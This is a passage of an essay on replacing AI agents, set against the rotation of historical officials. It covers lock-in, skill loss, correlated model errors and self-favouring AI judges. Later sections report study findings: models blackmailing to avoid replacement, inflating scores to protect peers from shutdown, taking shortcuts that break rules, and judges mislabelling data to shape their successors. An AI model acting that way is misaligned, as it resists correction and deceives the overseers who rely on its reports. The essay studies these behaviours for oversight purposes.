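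*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. It also suggests reading the protests as grief and not as a rational judgement about lost capability. Lai's posts only partly support that reading, since a business owner whose methods have just stopped working has a practical complaint. Still, rulers would have recognised what the researcher warned about. Kuang Zhong's 20,000 petitioners in Suzhou also made it easier for the court to leave him in his post.

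### What it costs a company to switch

Companies can come to depend on a model without anyone being fond of it. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers.

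The chairmen compared these models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warned that removing entrenched Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword to their report is less definite. It mentions years when describing how earlier technologies became embedded, but says that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

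The delivery company DoorDash gave the most specific estimate. It told the committees that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Because it was under investigation, it had some reason to say that it could stop easily, though it acknowledged one case where it could not.

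DoorDash's experience suggests that a company can switch AI models without losing much. In July 2026 it was using Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, for the simpler parts of automated code review and an Anthropic model for the harder parts. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that in the company's tests this pair had outperformed its existing combination of two other Anthropic models, at lower cost. Code review suits such comparisons because a company can run the old and new systems on the same changes and see which catches more errors.

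An embedded model is harder to replace because a company has built other systems around it. Engineers have to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, adjust the software that reads its output, repeat any extra training on the company's data, and test the whole system again. In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the format of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Newer models are probably much less sensitive to such details, but a company with hundreds of prompts still has to check them.

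It also has to know which model it is using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have been using one without knowing. To address this, the chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

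Open weights change who can remove a model. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from everyone at once because it ran on OpenAI's computers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, so Alibaba cannot withdraw them. Airbnb uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It would still depend on a developer for better models, and the chairmen point out that some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

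### Where the comparison fails

A sceptic could accept most of this evidence and still reject the comparison with officials. Unlike any human official, an agent with its memory switched off starts every session as a newcomer. It could check invoices for ten years without learning a single supplier's name, so its entrenchment would stay at zero in the simple model of tenure.

Even an agent with memory lacks most of what made officials dangerous. It has no relatives to protect and cannot marry into a local family. An Ottoman judge took bribes because he expected months without income, but an agent needs no income. Officials resisted removal because they would lose money and status, but an agent need not want to stay, since it may lose nothing it cares about when it stops running. Its owner can also read its notes and test a successor on the same work before replacing it, which no emperor could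 do with a magistrate.

The sceptic is right about many agents, particularly those that do short, separate tasks. But companies have good reasons to leave memory switched on. Du describes it as the deciding feature in personal assistants, coding agents and other uses, so the agents in the most responsible posts are likely to have memory.

The point about kin and home provinces also needs qualifying, because every model has a developer. Ming examiners slightly favoured even strangers from their own province. Nobody has shown that the Claude model which graded Claude's share of Anthropic's research was biased, and it is not obvious which way a bias would run. Still, the rule of avoidance would have required a model from another company to do the grading.

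In tests, some models have tried to avoid being replaced, but dependence on an agent can grow even if the agent isn't trying to stay.

### Dependence without a motive

Even a loyal governor could become entrenched without meaning to. The more serious form of this problem with AI agents may be that people no longer know how to do the work themselves.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The system was also a simple detection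 tool, not an agent. The comparison is still relevant because it measures how well people perform once the system is gone.

A randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published in early 2026, found a similar problem among people who were still learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise an agent that writes code. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations did much better than those who let it write everything.

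Other common measures are weaker evidence of dependence. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but a carpenter may use an electric saw that much and still be able to cut wood by hand. Anthropic's economic research also estimates what would remain of various jobs without the tasks Claude performs. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticketing, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiation. These estimates describe the content of jobs, not workers' abilities, although a travel agent who no longer plans trips will presumably get worse at it.

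The developer may have a motive to keep customers dependent even where the agent has none. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions and chose quotations that supported their case. But any company that sells AI by subscription gains when its customers find it hard to leave, whether or not it intends this.

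The two kinds of dependence call for different precautions. If the furniture company has tied its invoice system to one model, it can reduce the risk by testing a second model every few months. That will not help if the last employee who understood the suppliers has retired, because the company still could not tell whether the invoices were right. The company would have to keep an employee in practice at handling invoices, and pay for work that the agent could do more cheaply.

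## What replacing an AI agent removes and what it leaves

A company can replace an AI agent one part at a time, which no ruler could do with an official. Suppose the furniture company no longer trusts the agent that has checked its invoices for a year. It has five options:

1. Start a fresh instance. The new instance has the same weights and reads the same notes, so nothing disappears except what the old one had not written down.
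2. Wipe the memory. The next instance no longer knows that one supplier sends its credit notes late. It also loses the mistaken note that another supplier never overcharges.
3. Reissue the credentials. The company cancels the agent's digital keys and creates new ones, ideally with only the permissions the job needs.
4. Move to a new version from the same developer. The weights change, but the notes and the keys stay unless the company changes them too.
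5. Move to another developer's model. The weights change more, and the company stops depending on the first developer.

The table shows how each option, used alone, affects the five things that officials accumulate. The last column adds the model's dispositions, the tendencies that training has built into its weights.

| Replacement | Allies | Private knowledge | Subordinates | Access to money and systems | People who would lose by removal | Dispositions in the weights |
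|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | Stay | Only unsaved context goes | Stay | Stays | Stay | Stay |
| Wiped memory | Stay | Notes go, code stays | Stay | Stays | Stay | Stay |
| Reissued credentials | Stay | Stays | Stop if they used the old keys | Goes, unless the company grants it again | Stay | Stay |
| New version, same developer | Some go | Notes and code stay | Stay | Stays | Some have to adapt | Change in part |
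| Another developer's model | Most go | Notes and code stay if handed over | Stay | Stays | More have to adapt | Change more, with some overlap |

No single option removes everything, so a company that wants a complete break has to combine several. Reissuing credentials probably achieves the most for the effort. It cuts off access the agent no longer needs and stops any forgotten program that relied on the old keys, which is one way to discover such programs. But an administrator who is afraid of breaking something may copy the old list of permissions, which leaves the agent's access unchanged.

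None of the five options restores employees' skill at checking invoices. If they have lost it, they will need the new agent as much as they needed the old one.

### Copies share their weights

A new magistrate might be lazier or more honest than the last one, but he was a different person, and even non-disruptive turnover among Soviet officials brought in someone new. Two instances of a model have the same weights. If the model tends to accept an invoice when the covering letter sounds urgent, a fresh instance will have the same tendency, even with an empty memory and new keys. Making the company's invoice and payroll agents swap jobs, as Mao's generals swapped regions, would not remove the tendency if both agents run on the same model.

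Another benefit of rotation is that a newcomer may expose what his predecessor did, as Hüsrev Pasha tried to do in Egypt. Shared weights weaken this benefit too, because a second copy of the invoice model would probably approve most of the invoices the first copy approved.

A fresh instance can still help correct mistakes that began in the old session. If a misleading email early in the week convinced the agent that a supplier had raised its prices, an instance that never saw the email may question the bills. This works only if the old instance did not save its conclusion in a note.

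In the simple model of tenure, a bad disposition lowers the agent's value by the same amount every year, whichever copy is running. It is not a form of entrenchment, which grows with time in the post. The company therefore needs different weights, because changing the length of tenure cannot reduce this loss.

### How different is another model?

A model from another developer has different weights, but it may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice exams. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer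 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

Some of this agreement arises because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and people would tend to choose the same ones too. But a few pairs of models agreed far more than that could explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

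Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by about seven percentage points on one set of questions and two on the other, so most of the overlap remains when a customer switches to another developer's model. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. This is a problem for customers, who will usually want to replace one good model with another.

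Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. A simple measure of similarity is

(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

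If the two models' results actually match on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

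Both studies used older models, and results on exam questions may not carry over to invoices. But if the trend has continued, today's leading models overlap more than those did. The furniture company can expect a model from a different developer to catch some of the overcharges the old one missed, but fewer than an unrelated checker of the same ability would.

### Traits passed through training data

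Developers often train one model (the student) on text produced by another (the teacher), because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. A successor may therefore have learned from the model it replaces, just as many of the private secretaries from Shaoxing had trained under one another.

In the most obvious form of this, the student copies how the teacher works. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) studied an open model that had learned programming from records of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but even its successful attempts shared only about a fifth of the teacher's characteristic patterns of tool use. A company that replaced Claude with this model would still keep some of Claude's ways of working.

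In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's, although no animal had appeared in the lists it was trained on.

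This could matter for succession, because a developer cannot filter out a trait that no single example shows. But the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adding a small set of adjustable numbers. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in 13 per cent without it. The untrained model did so in 9 per cent.

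Two months later, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that more data makes the teacher's trait clearer. The teacher's favourite animal stood out from every alternative in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. They also trained students on unrelated data from a teacher instructed to be evil. As the data grew from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11 to 34 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a student of an ordinary teacher. Traits also passed between models from different families, though less clearly.

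These results do not answer the objection from Nief and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues also used mainly LoRA. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is closer to ordinary practice because its students learned from records of agents' work. They picked up unsafe habits even after a filter had cleaned the records. But the cleaned records still differed visibly from a normal agent's. The unsafe teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with about 65 for the normal agent, so the transfer may not have been very mysterious.

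Ordinary imitation is the better-established risk for a company choosing a successor. The invoice agent's notes can also influence the successor, without any training. If the notes describe a supplier as trustworthy, a model from any developer may rely on that description.

### A rule of avoidance for AI judges

Developers and customers increasingly use AI models to grade the work of other models. A counterpart to the rule of avoidance would bar a model from grading work by its own family, meaning models that the same developer built on the same base.

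*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a rule is necessary. Judges from four model families compared pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgements in all. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism was towards other models in its family.

To test whether judges favor their own model family, Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and compared the judges on them. Simply checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' made the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, mainly because Qwen models wrote the best answers and Yi models the worst.

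| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every judge favoured its own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Ming examiners gave candidates from their own province a smaller advantage, about 1.8 points, although the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

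Hiding which model wrote an answer, as Ming copyists hid the candidates' handwriting, does not seem to do much to stop AI judges favouring their own answers. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. A likely reason is that text from a judge's own model family is more predictable to it, which hiding the name does not change. Awuni and colleagues found that each word-piece of such text was about twice as predictable to a judge as other text, and that adjusting for this reduced the favouritism by 61 per cent.

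Other studies found little or no favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of it when leading models graded their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for differences in quality by comparing judges with human graders, and found no significant preference in any family. The bias probably varies with the task and the model. A company would have to test its own judges, preferably on answers that people have already graded.

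Awuni and colleagues also found a bigger problem that avoidance would not solve. When they showed judges the same two answers in the opposite order, the judges changed their verdict 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The easiest improvement is therefore to show each pair in both orders, which they did before measuring favouritism.

A ban on models judging their own family would also miss similar models from different families. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

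The Han court extended avoidance to cover such indirect ties, and Cai Yong complained that the extended rule left posts empty. AI judges could run out even faster. Suppose only three developers, A, B and C, make models good enough to judge one another. If no model may judge its own family and no two families may judge each other, then A must judge B, B must judge C and C must judge A, or the reverse. The three mutuals law is thought to have banned this kind of ring, and a company that also banned it would have no AI judges left. The company can probably accept the ring, because the Han feared that officials would trade favours, and nobody has shown that models from different developers do this.

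### Models that face replacement

Officials often resisted removal because they had something to lose. In experiments, some AI models have also acted as though they had something to lose, although they may not.

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models in scenarios where the model worked for a fictional company and discovered that the company planned to replace it. In one scenario, the model also learned that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic reported that models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). It also said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

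Newer Claude models have stopped doing this in the original tests. According to The Jerusalem Post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic managed it. Training an older model on good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests cut its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a moral dilemma worked equally well with far less data. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. A perfect score may therefore show only that a model has learned to behave well in scenarios like the tests.

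The original scenarios were also extreme. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that attempts at self-preservation almost vanished when the prompt did not stress the importance of the model's goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Companies rarely write prompts that stress the goal in this way.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary office work instead. Each of the seven tasks had an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one, the model had to finish an analysis before the company shut down the machine it was running on. In another, it had to hand over support tickets at the end of a shift and could leave unauthorised notes for its later sessions. Models took shortcuts of the kind under study in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini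 models accounted for two-thirds of these. The rate rose by about 16 percentage points when the approved procedure could not finish the task. Much of the behaviour may therefore have been an attempt to finish the task rather than to stay in the post.

Models may also protect one another. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had one model evaluate a second model's work when an accurate evaluation would lead to the second model's shutdown. Nobody told the evaluator to prevent the shutdown, but Kahn reports that all seven models in the study did so at significant rates, for example by inflating scores. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash stopped the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to continue. A later version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and finds the behaviour in all eight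 models.

This looks like a family circle, and it could give an agent AI allies in addition to any human ones. But Soviet officials protected one another because they had broken the same rules and would have suffered together. The models had no such common interest, and the researchers do not know why they acted this way. They may have been playing a part they knew from fiction, or overapplying a lesson about avoiding harm. Either explanation would make the behaviour easier to train away than a family circle was to break up. Until developers train it away, a company should not let one agent's report decide whether another stays.

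### How long to keep an agent

The simple model of tenure can also estimate how often a company should replace an agent. An agent that inherits good notes does not have to travel and learns much faster than an official. Suppose τ is 0.05 years, so that it acquires 63 per cent of the skill in about 18 days, and that a handover costs only K = 0.1. As before, let a = 10 and c = 1. The exponential term is now too small to matter, and the condition for the best tenure becomes

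0.5 + 0.1 = T²/2

The best tenure is √1.2 years, or about 1.1. The yearly average is then 8.9, compared with 4.9 for the official. Replacing the agent every month would reduce the average to 3.9, because each new agent would spend too much of its month learning.

This result assumes that entrenchment returns to zero at each replacement. But the handover takes little effort only because the successor reads its predecessor's notes, and some of the entrenchment may be in those notes. They may contain unexamined exceptions for favoured suppliers, or instructions that only an agent can follow. Any entrenchment in the notes keeps growing whichever agent holds the post, as the power of the clerks did in a Chinese county.

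If a share s of the entrenchment survives in memory, that share causes an average loss of 5s a year over ten years, and replacing the agent doesn't reduce it. Each replacement resets only the remaining share, 1 − s, to zero, so the best tenure lengthens to √(1.2/(1 − s)). The table compares keeping the memory with wiping it, assuming that an agent without notes takes ten times as long to learn the job.

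| What happens at each replacement | Best tenure | Yearly average over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Notes stay, all entrenchment resets | 1.1 years | 8.9 |
| Notes stay, half the entrenchment survives in them | 1.5 years | 6.7 |
| Notes stay, all the entrenchment survives in them | No replacement | 4.9 |
| Company wipes the notes, all entrenchment resets | 3.2 years | 6.8 |

In the third case, replacing the agent every year would lower the average from 4.9 to 4.4, because the company would go through ten handovers and remove nothing. Wiping the memory is better over ten years, even though each new agent learns slowly. Over five years it is worse than letting the agent keep its notes and its post, which averages 7.4, because entrenchment has less time to build up.

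Judging by these numbers, which are invented, a company should probably spend more effort sorting the notes than choosing the date of replacement. An employee could keep the facts, such as the supplier's late credit notes, and delete the judgements, such as the claim that another supplier never overcharges. This would take staff time at every handover, and the employee would have to know enough about invoices to tell facts from judgements.

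### How the Defense Department replaced Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to replace Claude, an AI model already part of many of its systems. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, as Federal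 Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

The 180 days ran out at the start of September. About a week later, Emil Michael, who runs the department's research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude. The change took longer than planned because Claude was in several systems, according to a summary of the BBC's report by the Korean news site iNews24, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

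The whole replacement therefore took about seven months, close to the six DoorDash expected to need for its one embedded model. An 18-day learning period is reasonable for an agent with a narrow job and good notes, but an organisation that has built a model into its systems should expect a much longer handover.

Michael said the change had gone very well and that military users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had led the department's side of the argument, so he had reason to say this. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government computers. This official attributed the difference to restrictions within the department's general AI platform, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Those restrictions seem to have affected this person's work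 more than the choice of model did.

The department removed Claude because of a dispute about terms, not as a form of rotation. But the dispute exposed the department's reliance on a single model, a problem unrelated to Claude's conduct. Michael said this reliance had been a mistake, whoever made the model, because the leading developer can change from month to month. The department now uses several models. Its commanders also began calling smaller suppliers, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

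The replacement removed Claude and Anthropic's conditions on its use. Palantir continued to run Maven, much as the clerks stayed when a magistrate left. That continuity probably helped the switch, since Michael said the Maven work had moved months before the rest. It may also make the department harder to separate from Palantir than from any developer whose model Palantir uses.

### Rules that make switching easier

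The European Union has tried to make it easier to change suppliers through its Data Act, which covers cloud services in general. Most of the act has applied since September 2025. A supplier cannot require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may not charge for switching.

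The act probably covers an agent that a company rents over the internet, although it was written mainly for storage and business software. The furniture company could then take its invoices with it, and most likely the agent's notes, because the act includes data generated by a customer's use of a service. It could not take the model's weights, which belong to the developer. The act also doesn't require a rival's model to work as well with the same instructions, so the company would still have to rewrite and test its instructions.

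The act addresses lock-in, where a customer keeps a supplier because leaving costs too much. It doesn't address entrenchment in the agent's notes, and could even help it persist, because the easier it is to move an agent's memory to another developer's model, the more likely a company is to move all of it without reading it.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on buying AI, Memorandum M-25-22. It directs federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have covered the classified work in the dispute with Anthropic.

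Federal buying rules also set something close to a fixed term. Service contracts have traditionally run for no more than five years, including extensions, after which the agency is supposed to let others compete. The current supplier can bid again, and it knows the agency's systems better than its rivals do. It usually wins, so the competition does more to control the price than to limit entrenchment.

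### Who decides when to replace an agent

Someone has to decide when to make a replacement and whether the successor is good enough. In China the Ministry of Personnel did this, relying on reports from governors who had their own reasons to keep or move an official. A company with thousands of agents may ask an AI system for advice on these decisions, because no employee has time to read all the agents' work.

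An adviser might simply favour whatever is in place. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this. A model is given performance figures for a current system and a possible replacement, and is asked whether the gain justifies the change. It answers twice with the same figures, once as the current system and once as the replacement. If it recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, but switching when it plays the replacement, its answer depends on its role. A company could run this test on any model before taking its advice.

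The adviser could also influence later versions, since developers use AI judges to select the examples that train them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied how judges behave when they know their judgments affect training. They showed each judge records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In one version, the prompt added that developers would use records labelled "no" to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

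Five Claude judges then gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. When the prompt said instead that the other label would discourage the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent on the same records, with the same correct answers. A stricter definition of following instructions cut the Claude judges' error rates to between 7 and 23 per cent, partly because several often declined to give a label.

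Judges from other developers made far fewer errors, between 1 and 14 per cent. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen records about values that Claude models tend to defend, and they did not look as hard for subjects that might affect the others. The experiment therefore shows that some judges will give a false answer to influence their successors, but not that Claude is a worse judge in general. Gu Yanwu wanted to let a good magistrate nominate his successor, but the Qing never put the idea into practice. A developer that lets a model grade the training data for its next version gives it some of the same power over its successor, perhaps without noticing.

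A judge from another family would reduce this risk, provided the company had tested it on cases with known answers. The company can also fix the date of each review in advance, so that no adviser controls the timing. Sun Piyang did something similar when he had candidates draw lots. Yu Shenxing's objection to the lottery would apply here too, because a fixed date ignores how well the agent is working and how difficult its job is. A company could answer it by fixing only the review date and having a person compare the old and new agents on the same work before deciding whether to make the change.
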